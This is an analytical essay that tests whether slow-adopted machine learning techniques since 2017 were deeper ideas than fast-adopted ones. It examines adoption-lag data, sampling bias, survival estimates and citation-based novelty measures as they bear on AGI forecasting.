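# Classifying machine learning advances since 2017 as engineering increments or conceptual insights

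## The claim being tested and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data, unlike older programs, which followed rules people wrote by hand. Since 2017, researchers have published many techniques for improving language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers put some of these techniques into their leading models within months and left others unused for years.

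The delays matter to people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a hypothetical system that matches or beats human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. One explanation for the delays is that the techniques adopted quickly were local improvements that took little effort, while those adopted slowly were deeper ideas. If so, and if AGI still needs deeper ideas, the speed of recent adoption is a poor guide to how soon those ideas will take effect. This explanation is plausible, but it is worth testing because it is easy to construct in hindsight.

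### How developers build a language model

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. The connections between units have strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the network's output is and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over a very large number of examples. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for such a network. Its central mechanism is attention, which was already a few years old and lets the network pick out the words in a passage that matter most for interpreting a given word. Most leading general-purpose models are still transformers.

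Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run a very large amount of text through the network, which learns mainly by predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In post-training, developers shape the model's behavior. They may train it further on chosen examples, or reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Rewarding checkable answers helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release.

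Researchers measure computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips. At that machine's top speed of roughly 85 trillion operations per second, the experiments would have taken five or six days. Barnett's estimate for multi-token prediction, a 2024 technique in which a model learns to predict several words ahead at once, is nearly ten thousand times larger.

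### Increments, insights and adoption lag

An *engineering increment* is a local improvement to a component or process that doesn't change its role in the system. A *conceptual insight* is an idea that changes what a system computes or learns, or how developers build systems, and that further techniques depend on.

Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training techniques from two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and marked 13 of them as more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent operations. Those 13 cannot have changed what the network computes, but they may have changed how developers build systems. Several of them split the training of one model across many chips. Very large models depend on such methods, so a reasonable person could call them either engineering increments or conceptual insights.

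The requirement that further techniques build on an insight favours older work, because it takes years to see whether they will. An idea published in 2026 cannot fully qualify yet, however deep it turns out to be.

*Adoption lag* is the time from a technique's first publication to its use in leading systems. The adopters here are the developers of frontier models, rather than the people or businesses that "adoption" often refers to. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of research by AI companies, offers a workable way to record adoption. The study treated the earliest publication that introduced a technique, including preprints, as its origin. It then checked the papers describing the ten largest publicly documented language models, as of June 2023, for evidence that each model used the technique.

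A lag's end point needs to be defined as carefully as its start. *First use* is the date of the first leading model known to contain the technique. *Standard use* is the date from which most new leading models contain it. These dates can be years apart, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing which one it ends at.

Two techniques show why the labels matter. The first, published by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, is called auxiliary-loss-free load balancing. It applies to networks that contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and send each piece of text to only a few of them. When most of the text goes to the same few experts, the others go mostly unused. The usual remedy was to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which could make the model somewhat worse at its real task. DeepSeek's method drops the penalty and slightly adjusts the routing scores so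 that overloaded experts receive less text. This is an increment because the router does the same job as before, only better. Barnett dates the method to 28 August 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, which used it, came out four months later, at the end of December.

The transformer is at the other end. It changed how networks process language, and many later techniques in Barnett's catalogue modify it or make it run faster. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts five years from the invention of the transformer to ChatGPT, its first commercial success.

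Suppose somebody publishes a missing idea for AGI in January 2028. It will be in a frontier model by May if it is adopted as quickly as the load-balancing method was, but its effect won't arrive until 2033 if it takes as long as the transformer took to lead to ChatGPT. A forecaster who estimates the lag from all recent techniques together will predict a date near the earlier one if most of those techniques are small improvements. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether labeling a technique an increment or an insight helps predict its lag.

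This pair makes the claim look stronger than it should, because the four months are counted to first use and the five years to a hit product. OpenAI's first GPT model, which appeared in June 2018, was a transformer. If it counts as a leading model of its day, the transformer's lag to first use was about one year. DeepSeek was also adopting its own method, so it didn't have to notice, understand and come to trust someone else's result. Most of the gap between four months and five years could come from such choices of endpoint and example rather than from a difference in depth.

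### The argument and three ways it can fail

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The techniques since 2017 that developers adopted quickly were engineering increments.
2. The techniques that they adopted slowly were conceptual insights.
3. AGI still needs one or more conceptual insights.
4. So the fast adoption of recent techniques does not show that the missing ideas will take effect fast.

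The argument supports only the conclusion that the quick cases are the wrong ones to reason from. To forecast that the missing ideas will be slow to arrive, one has to add the premise that depth itself causes delay and will continue to do so. Many people who use the argument move from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one without noticing, I suspect because the history of the transformer is so familiar.

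Adoption dates cannot test the third premise. If AGI needs no new insight, forecasts depend on how far existing methods can scale, not on how long an insight would take to arrive. Adoption dates are relevant to the other two premises, where the argument can fail in three ways.

The correlation may not exist. Some increments may have taken years to go into use and some insights almost no time, and in a sample of a few dozen techniques, a few such cases would be enough to spoil the pattern. Biased labeling could also produce the pattern even if there is no real correlation. Whoever assigns the labels usually knows how long each technique took, and a technique that followed a long struggle is apt to look deep.

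Alternatively, the correlation is real but has another cause. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the transformer's five years went into scaling up, and that this scaling has now happened, so a frontier lab willing to bet on a new idea could give it vast compute straight away. On this account, the transformer was slow because it lacked a *complementary input*, something a technique needs before it becomes useful, such as compute, chips, software, data or a capable base model. Another possible cause is *integration cost*, the work of fitting a technique into existing training and serving software. The cause affects the forecast, because a lab can already own the compute that an earlier insight had to wait for, whereas if depth itself causes delay, it will do so again. But having the compute speeds up a new idea only if a lab is willing to bet on it. Alexander also expects labs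 not to risk new paradigms while the current one still turns scale into results, and that reluctance would itself cause delay.

Finally, the pattern may hold for past ideas but not for future ones. The field has far more researchers and money than it had in 2017, and AI systems can do part of the research, all of which could shorten the lag. The lag could also lengthen if the missing idea runs badly on the chips and software that companies have spent years tuning for transformers.

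### How forecasters count insights

Some forecasters centre their method on the number of missing insights. In a review of published forecasts, the research group Epoch AI describes a formal model of this kind. The model starts from a probability distribution over the fraction of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. It then fits a straight line to the accumulation since 1945 of a historical list of discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s network design for handling sequences, and extends the line. The model gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000.

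When Epoch AI's staff rated five such models, they gave this one an average weight of 0.03 out of 1, against 0.50 for one that compares training compute with the computation in biological brains. The straight line is a weak point because, as the review notes, it is too optimistic if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds discovery up. The calculation, as the review describes it, also lacks a separate term for the time between finding an insight and putting it to use, which matters for the present question.

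Less formal forecasts share that gap. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023), a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gave AGI a 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years and put the median at around 2075. TsviBT reasoned that some needed ideas seem to be missing and nobody knows how many. A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from mid-2025, did put a number on the lag for "neuralese", a proposal that models reason in internal numerical states instead of words. The reader could easily imagine it taking three years to reach production, because it would mean changing fairly fundamental things about model architecture. The claim under test rests on the same inference, from a deep change to a delay of years.

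Other readers of the same post disagreed about how to count insights. One thought AGI was about one key breakthrough away, followed by a bunch of smaller tweaks. A year earlier, this reader would have guessed four or five. They counted reasoning models as one breakthrough that had since arrived, and the rest of the drop came from changing their mind about what was missing after a year of experiments and reading. Another reader set a higher bar for key insights and saw only one since about 2010, the transformer or whatever else brought in the GPT era, followed by significant but smaller improvements. On that count, somebody who said "two insights away" in 2010 and "one" in 2025 might have been right both times. A third reader asked by what date the single-breakthrough prediction would count as false.

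An older form of the dispute dates from 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began debating whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everything else behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews their predictions and treats one strand of the debate as a question of whether progress comes from a handful of big insights or from many small ones. It gives that point to Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little things. A critic replied that the main difference was far more compute, plus the engineering needed to use it. The critic argued that the first system to reach a new level often contains many hacks that later versions drop. They expected a simple system to match GPT-4 within two or three years, with at most two concrete insights separating it from GPT-3.

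So one side counted a hundred improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the other counted somewhere between zero and two. They were counting different things, and neither had a rule for what to count. The exchange also raised the question of whether people can tell a clever hack from a deep insight beforehand, or only in retrospect. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the further possibility that AGI may come from long, incremental work, after which nobody looking back can find the key insights. Premise 3 would then be false, because AGI would have needed a great deal of new work but no single idea that anyone could name or date.

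### The order of work

A fair test therefore has to fix its rules before it looks for the pattern. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a sample of techniques published since 2017, and date each one's publication, first use and standard use.
2. Judge each technique on three criteria, without consulting its lag: how new the idea was, how large and general its gains were, and which complementary inputs it had to wait for.
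3. Compare those judgments with the lags, and check whether scale, integration cost or the need for a capable base model explains the delays better than depth does.
4. Work out what, if anything, the result allows one to project for ideas that AGI may still need.

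## Choosing techniques and measuring how long adoption took

A fair test needs a list of techniques chosen without regard to how long adoption took. Two published lists come close. Barnett compiled one to study how much compute it takes to develop a new algorithm, and *Who is leading in AI?* uses the other to compare companies by their research. Neither project had a reason to prefer techniques that spread quickly, but both lists lean towards such techniques because they contain only techniques that somebody adopted.

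### Two samples of adopted techniques

Barnett started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and looked for the pre-training techniques behind them. The search also covered Llama 2, the original LLaMA and DeepSeek-V2, because Llama 3 grew out of the first two and DeepSeek-V3 largely out of the third. Barnett included a technique if the developers had used it or had cited it as the inspiration for a modification, even if it had received little attention elsewhere. The 36 techniques cover areas such as network design, data preparation, low-precision arithmetic and ways of spreading one training run over thousands of chips.

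*Who is leading in AI?*, by Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen, took candidate techniques from a 2023 survey of language models and looked for each one in ten models, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Meta's LLaMA. Twenty-six techniques came at least partly from a company and appeared in at least one of the ten models. The study's spreadsheet, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), lists origins and adoptions on separate sheets, so other researchers can match them using a different rule.

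Each list has two entries from before 2017. Dropping them leaves 34 techniques on Barnett's list and 24 on the other. Although both lists are careful attempts to record what went into leading language models, they share only four of their 54 distinct techniques: the transformer, rotary position embedding, SwiGLU, and the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, which developers use to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. The difference in dates explains some of the mismatch, since *Who is leading in AI?* stops in June 2023 and Barnett's list runs to the end of 2024. The compilers also divided techniques more or less finely. Barnett counts the 2017 transformer paper as one entry, while Cottier and colleagues count its general design, its encoder-decoder form and its method of marking word positions separately. An average lag over their list therefore gives that paper triple weight.

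Barnett's list also counts multi-token prediction twice, once for the paper that proposed it in April 2024 and once for DeepSeek's version, which Barnett dates to the DeepSeek-V3 report. Barnett likewise dates DeepSeek's latent attention and Meta's Llama 3 scaling laws to the reports of the models that used them. The lag for these three entries is therefore zero by construction. It reflects a company's decision to publish a technique and a model together, and leaves out the months of private work before that.

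The gaps in the two lists affect the lags in different ways:

- Closed models are mostly missing. Barnett used only open models, and Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because their developers had disclosed too little. If OpenAI quietly used a technique a year before Meta wrote about it, the measured lag is a year too long.
- Barnett leaves out post-training altogether. *Who is leading in AI?* includes some of it, such as training on human preferences, but it credits a model with a technique if the same company later released a variant that used it. PaLM counts as having instruction tuning because Google later made FLAN-PaLM. For a lag, the variant's date is the right one.
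- Work from universities alone is absent from the list of 26. RMSNorm came from Edinburgh and Zurich, which would keep it off that list however many models used it.
- Developers cite their own work more. Barnett notes that DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 techniques catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. In-house techniques have an obvious head start.
- Neither list includes techniques that nobody adopted.

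Cottier and colleagues also rejected a few techniques whose origin they could not establish. Weight decay, for example, which discourages large weights during training, goes back through older statistics to ridge regression. They warn that their choices of techniques, origins and models are "somewhat arbitrary", and I think readers should take that warning literally. Neither list is a random sample, so both are useful for finding cases, but an average taken from either would need correction.

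### Five components and their dates

Five components of current language models, all on Barnett's list, show how much the definitions matter. Each has a fairly simple function.

- RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range by dividing them by their root mean square. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, offered it as a drop-in replacement for layer normalization, which also subtracts the average.
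- SwiGLU, from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changes the part of each transformer layer that processes every word separately. It multiplies two transformed copies of the input together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through.
- Rotary position embedding encodes word order. It rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares, by an angle that grows with a word's position, so that the comparison depends on how far apart two words are.
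- Grouped-query attention saves memory traffic when a model writes text. Attention runs as many parallel units, called heads, which normally each store their own data about earlier words. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, had groups of heads share it.
- Multi-token prediction, from Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gives the network an extra output during training for each further word that it has to predict.

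The table gives each lag from Barnett's publication date, to the nearest month. The Llama column shows the lag when only one company's models count. The last column gives an upper limit, as explained below.

| Component | Published | Lag to first use | Lag to first use in Llama | Lag to standard use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 16 October 2019 | 26 months (Gopher, December 2021) | 40 months (LLaMA, February 2023) | at most 74 months |
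| SwiGLU | 12 February 2020 | 26 months (PaLM, April 2022) | 36 months (LLaMA, February 2023) | at most 51 months |
| Rotary position embedding | 3 February 2021 | 14 months (PaLM, April 2022) | 25 months (LLaMA, February 2023) | at most 59 months |
| Grouped-query attention | 22 May 2023 | 2 months (Llama 2, July 2023) | 2 months (Llama 2, July 2023) | at most 31 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 30 April 2024 | 8 months (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | not in Llama 3 | not established |

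### Where the lag ends

The median lag to first use is 14 months. If only Llama models count, it is 36 months for the same techniques and publication dates. Someone could therefore argue that the field absorbs ideas quickly or slowly by choosing which models to count.

First use is a single event that a reader can check, but it depends on the most adventurous developer. The more developers there are, the sooner one of them will try a given technique. The lag to first use could therefore shrink over the years even if no company became quicker to adopt techniques.

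Standard use is closer to what a forecaster cares about, but nobody announces it. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (May 2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used variant of its kind in recent language models, so it had become standard by then, perhaps much earlier. For the other three components with a figure in the last column, the evidence comes from a comparison of open models by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2025). Raschka describes grouped-query attention as the new standard, treats RMSNorm as no longer new and notes that rotary embeddings have replaced older ways of encoding position. The limits in the table run to the end of 2025. They show when somebody described each change, which had happened earlier.

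A better method would be to list the leading models released in each quarter, record which of them contain the component, and date adoption to the first quarter in which more than half do, provided the share stays above half afterward. The threshold matters because some developers never converge. If the rule required every leading model to use grouped-query attention, the technique would still not count as adopted. Raschka points out that the first OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, kept ordinary attention, although a larger version used grouped queries three months later. DeepSeek compresses the stored data instead of sharing it.

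The model's release date is also a problem, because developers choose most of a network's design before pre-training begins and the public sees the result months later. Meta's model card for Llama 2 gives January to July 2023 as the training period, and the grouped-query paper appeared on 22 May, so Meta may have settled on the technique before it could have read the paper. This is plausible, since Ainslie and colleagues report that Markus Rabe had independently developed the same method and released code for it. The two months between paper and model are therefore probably a poor measure of how fast a company can take up an idea from outside.

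### Where the lag begins

The start of the lag is just as open to choice. Rotary position embedding first appeared in a series of Chinese-language blog posts by Jianlin Su. Su (2021) set out the method in *Transformer Upgrade Path* on 23 March 2021, and interdb.jp's *17.2. Positional Encoding* dates the first version of the formal paper to 20 April. Barnett's date, 3 February, is earlier than both and presumably belongs to the first post in the series. Counting from the formal paper instead of Barnett's date moves the start by eleven weeks, which shortens a 14-month lag to less than a year. A researcher who searched only for formal papers would not notice the difference.

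Pre-normalization, which moves the normalization step earlier in each layer, was harder to date because Cottier and colleagues found several possible origins. The survey they used credits one paper, the developers of a later model credit GPT-2 and another language model, and the GPT-2 paper cites work on image recognition. Cottier and colleagues chose the earliest known use in a transformer, which is sensible, but another reasonable rule would have added years to the measured lag.

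One could also measure adoption from the first appearance of the underlying idea. Layer normalization, which RMSNorm simplifies, and the gated linear unit, from which Shazeer built SwiGLU, both date from 2016. Researchers were encoding relative positions in transformers by 2018. Multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set of stored data, dates from 2019, and PaLM already used it. Gloeckle and colleagues credit a 2020 paper with an earlier form of multi-token prediction.

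All five lags are between roughly four and six years when measured from these older ideas to the same first uses, whereas the longest lag is thirteen times the shortest when measured from the papers in the table. Grouped-query attention was the last step in a development that took nearly four years, although its adoption looks almost instantaneous when measured from its own paper.

A small improvement to an existing technique can have a short lag because the original technique has already gone through its own. A researcher therefore has to date small improvements and large ideas by the same rule. Measuring small improvements from the papers that introduced them and large ideas from their first appearance will make the large ideas look slower, even if depth has no effect on adoption time.

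The search for the first idea has no natural stopping point. Shazeer traces one relative of SwiGLU back to 2007, which would make the lag about fifteen years. Choosing a parent for each technique also takes judgment. I chose the five above partly because the papers name them, but another reader might go back further for some.

A third possible starting point for measuring adoption is a technique's first success at scale. This has some appeal for multi-token prediction, which made small models worse and large ones better. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion adjustable weights, and think this pattern is a likely reason others had overlooked the method. On that view, nobody could have known before 2024 that it was worth adopting. Rotary embedding succeeded at a moderate scale almost at once. *Rotary embeddings*, a post by EleutherAI, a research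 group that builds open models, describes tests in the spring of 2021 on models with over a billion weights. By then the group had already added the method to four of its code libraries.

This definition excludes the wait for somebody to try an idea at scale, which is a large part of why adoption is slow. Shazeer tested SwiGLU on a fairly small network, and the first public evidence that it works at the largest scale may well be PaLM, which is also its first use. In that case, the measured lag would be zero.

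The adoption lag for multi-token prediction depends on which version is used as the starting point. With DeepSeek-V3 as the adopter, the lag is four to five years from the 2020 idea, eight months from the 2024 paper, and zero from DeepSeek's own version.

The best main measure is probably the time from the first public description, whether in a paper, a preprint or a blog post, to first use. Both events leave a dated record, and the measure doesn't require judging which earlier idea a technique came from. A researcher should then repeat the analysis, once with the date of the parent idea as the start and once with standard use as the end. If a difference between increments and insights appears under only one of these definitions, it is more likely to come from the definition than from the techniques.

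### Why lists of adopted techniques make adoption look fast

Each list includes only techniques that a developer adopted before the list closed. This leaves out techniques that no developer had adopted by then, which have the longest lags, so the average lag on each list is too low.

The bias is worst for recent techniques. Barnett's list ends with DeepSeek-V3, at the end of December 2024. A technique from February 2020, such as SwiGLU, could have taken almost five years to be adopted and still made the list. Multi-token prediction, from the end of April 2024, could have taken at most eight months and DeepSeek's load-balancing method at most four, and both took the maximum time.

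The list therefore cannot show that these techniques were adopted unusually quickly, because any technique from the same date that made the list would look at least as quick. Showing that would require counting the comparable techniques from 2024 that nobody had picked up by December, which the list omits.

The same effect can produce a false trend. In the table of five components, the lags to first use fall from 26 months for the two oldest to 2 and 8 months for the two newest. A list with a fixed closing date would tend to show falling lags even if nothing had changed, though developers may have become faster. The effect could also create a false link between depth and speed of adoption. If recent entries are mostly refinements, because the transformer was already in place, then refinements will seem to be adopted quickly just because they are recent.

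### Counting the techniques still waiting

A technique that nobody has adopted when a study ends is a *censored case*, meaning that only its minimum lag is known. Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in trials that end while some patients are still alive. They may know that a patient survived for at least three years, but not how long the patient will survive in total. Leaving censored techniques out biases the estimated lag downward, and so does treating their minimum lags as their actual lags.

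The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all adoption times up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of techniques still unadopted at lag t. At each lag where an adoption occurs, d is the number of techniques adopted, and n is the number still at risk, meaning those unadopted and under observation just before that lag. A censored technique counts towards n until its observation ends.

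The five lags to first use in the table are 2, 8, 14, 26 and 26 months. We can add five hypothetical techniques that nobody had adopted when observation stopped, after 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60 months.

| Lag t in months | Adopted at t (d) | At risk, adopted techniques only (n) | S(t) | At risk, with the five censored techniques (n) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.79 |
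| 14 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 26 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.33 |

The second row shows how the calculation works. Developers adopt one of the ten techniques at 2 months, and observation of another, an invented one, stops at 6 months. That leaves eight at risk at 8 months. Developers adopt one of those eight then, so the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 7/8, or 0.79.

The median lag is the first time at which S(t) is one half or below. It is 14 months for the adopted techniques alone and 26 months when the censored ones are included. Using only the adopted techniques would also suggest that every technique is in use after 26 months, whereas the estimate from the fuller sample is that a third are still unadopted. A plain count would give half, because five of the ten remain unadopted, but two of those five had less than a year to be adopted.

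With ten techniques, these figures are very uncertain, and the invented cases only illustrate the arithmetic. Still, adding five missing cases nearly doubles the median, and the real number of missing cases is far greater than five.

The method assumes that a technique that drops out of observation has the same prospects as those that remain, which is doubtful here. Some techniques have no prospects because they don't work. Others lose their chance when a developer finds something better, as may have happened to grouped-query attention at DeepSeek once the company had its own alternative. If the sample includes many such cases, S(t) levels off well above zero, and the estimate mixes up whether developers will ever adopt a technique with how long they take when they do.

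The second question is the relevant one for ideas that AGI may need, because a premise of the argument is that these ideas are good. Adding every failed proposal to the sample would therefore replace a downward bias with an upward one. The sample should consist of techniques that looked promising when they were new, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (February 2021) provides a ready-made group of this kind, since it tested many proposed changes to the transformer in a single setup. The group included SwiGLU, over a year before PaLM used it. It also included the Evolved Transformer, the Universal Transformer and the Funnel Transformer, which all finished with a larger prediction error than the unmodified design and appear on neither Barnett's list nor that of Cottier and colleagues.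 Following the whole group from 2021 would capture both successes and failures, without hindsight affecting the selection. Adoption time should still be measured from each technique's own publication, but a technique should count as at risk of adoption only from February 2021, since it had to remain of interest until then to enter the group.

### The missing record of failed designs

Even a rough count of failures is hard to get for more recent work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ArchSpace* that companies such as DeepSeek regularly publish new designs but rarely report which ideas they abandoned and why. From outside, a technique that four companies tried and dropped looks the same as one that nobody tried, but a study of lags needs to count the first as a failure and the second as a delay.

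Their literature survey gives an idea of how many cases are missing. It found 2,919 papers between November 2023 and October 2026 that changed a language model's internal computation and reported experiments. Barnett's list has only two architecture entries from that period, both from DeepSeek. The comparison is crude, because the list ends almost two years before the survey does and covers only two families of models. Most of the papers probably describe changes that would never have been useful to a leading developer. But if only one in a hundred described something worth adopting, there would be 29 such designs, compared with the two on Barnett's list.

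The survey also suggests that some good designs may go unnoticed. Papers with only university or independent authors make up about a third of the total but receive less than a tenth of the citations. This could mean that these papers are worse, or that company researchers don't read them. If the second explanation is even partly true, a list restricted to company research, like Cottier and colleagues' list, leaves out the techniques that took longest to be adopted.

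In November 2026 the team launched ArchSpace, a public platform meant to fill this gap. A contributor first posts a proposal that describes the change, the reason for it, the baseline and the test plan. After the experiments, the contributor submits the code, training logs, results, failed trials and a record of the choices made along the way. Other researchers check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The proposal is the valuable part for studying lags because it dates the idea before anyone knows whether it works.

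The tests come in two phases. In the first, contributors train models at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and compare how the error falls as compute grows. In the second, they train a model with a billion weights on about 160 billion words and word fragments. The platform requires them to compare only finished runs, because stopping runs early to save money can give the wrong ranking. In its baseline experiments, eleven runs of one design differed only in their training settings. The run that was leading before the final stage of training finished last, and the eventual winner had been eighth.

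Scale is a more serious limit. A billion weights is small compared with leading models, and multi-token prediction hurt small models but helped large ones. A trial of it on a platform of this size might have been recorded as a failure. Researchers who use such records should therefore treat a failure as "did not help at this scale" and keep the technique in the sample as a censored case, unless separate evidence shows that it also fails at larger scales.

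The platform also depends on volunteers, and companies have little reason to tell competitors which experiments to skip. Its records begin too late to correct the history since 2017. If a design proposed there in November 2026 takes as long to reach a leading model as SwiGLU did, researchers will not know its adoption lag until January 2029.

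## Judging whether a technique was a new idea

Knowing a technique's lag can bias the label, so a test of novelty should rely on evidence from the time of publication. Researchers who study innovation have devised several tests, some based on the technique itself and others only on citations. The transformer is a good test case because people who know it well disagree about how new it was.

### Changing the parts or changing how they fit together

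In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) asked why established companies sometimes fail when a product changes only slightly. They distinguished a product's components from the links between them. Each component embodies a core concept, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan. Innovations fall into four types, depending on whether they keep or overturn the core concepts and whether they keep or change the links.

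| | Links unchanged | Links changed |
|---|---|---|
| Core concepts kept | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan made of the same kinds of parts |
| Core concepts overturned | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

This test involves no calculation, only two questions for a judge to answer. Henderson and Clark stress that the types are matters of degree.

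The architectural type is the most likely to be misjudged, because its parts look familiar. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers that needed little new science. Xerox had invented the core technologies, yet it took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. A judge who looked only at the parts would call the small copier an increment. Under the definitions used here, a new arrangement of old parts can be a conceptual insight, because it can change how developers build systems.

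### Unusual combinations of references

Other tests need only a paper's reference list. They assume that new ideas come from combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, and that unusual pairs of cited journals are a sign of this. Brian Uzzi and colleagues proposed one such measure in 2013. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, give a revised version that starts with how common each pair of journals is:

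commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

N_ij is the number of times that papers in a given year cite journals i and j together. N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include i and j respectively, and N is the number of all pairs. Suppose 10,000 of a million pairs include journal i and 5,000 include journal j. Chance would produce about 50 pairs of i with j. If there are only 5, the commonness is 5/50, or 0.1. The paper's score is the negative natural logarithm of the 10th percentile of its pairs' commonness, so it depends on the paper's more unusual pairs. If that percentile is 0.1, the score is 2.3.

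Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan use a stricter measure. They count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and weight each pair by 1 − cos, where cos measures how similar the two journals are, based on which other journals papers cite alongside each of them. A new pair therefore counts for more when its journals are less similar.

Bornmann and colleagues compared both scores with tags that experts had given to 23,206 biomedical papers. A one standard deviation increase in the Uzzi-type score was associated with a 7.5% increase in the expected number of "new finding" tags and a 29% increase in "technical advance" tags. The same increase in the Wang score was associated with about 4% fewer "new finding" tags and almost no change in "technical advance" tags. The Wang score also depends on later papers, since it counts a new pair of journals only if another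 paper cites them together within the next three years.

Neither score suits machine learning. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, has 40 references, but only three are journal articles. One of the best-known papers in the field would therefore be judged on three pairs of journals. Treating conferences as journals would add pairs, but machine learning papers mostly cite the same few conferences, so even a very original paper could look ordinary.

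### Whether novel papers gain recognition later

The Wang measure still matters here because its inventors used it in the closest general test of whether novel work takes longer to be recognized. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001, across all disciplines, for 14 years. Only 11% made a new combination of journals, and 55% of those made just one, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it made a new combination but scored lower.

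Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit" (one of the 1% most cited articles in its field and year) than comparable articles with no new combination. They were less likely to be big hits in the first three years and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel articles had a significant advantage only when the researchers counted at least nine years of citations. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, and they tended to become big hits in other fields rather than their own.

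This looks like support for the claim that deeper ideas take effect more slowly. But a citation delay isn't an adoption lag, for several reasons:

- A big hit needs hundreds of other authors to write papers, while first use needs one developer to train one model.
- Authors cite work that they don't use, and companies use work without saying so.
- Big-hit status is relative. An article can miss the top 1% in its third year because others are doing even better, although people are already using its method.
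- The sample is journal articles from 2001. Machine learning researchers now post preprints and code, often on the same day.

The study also measures novelty with a score that agreed poorly with expert judgment in biomedicine. The study gives some reason to expect delays for novel work in general, but it provides no figure that a forecaster could apply to language models.

### The disruption index

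Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index for patents, and others later applied it to scientific papers. It rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it alone. The formula is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, the index is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20), or 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1. Researchers usually count citations over five years.

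Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk used the index in 2023 to report that science and technology had become less disruptive since 1945. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline to faulty records. When a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A plotting error had hidden 972,161 papers with that score. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers with the maximum score and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. Older records are more likely to be missing references, and without the affected papers the decline in science almost disappeared.

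Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), the original team, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they leave out every work with no references. They put it at 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, and that the data included 456 *For Dummies* guides. The reply makes a good case that some decline is real. For judging a single technique, however, the fault in the data matters more than the trend, because one missing reference list can make a minor paper appear highly disruptive.

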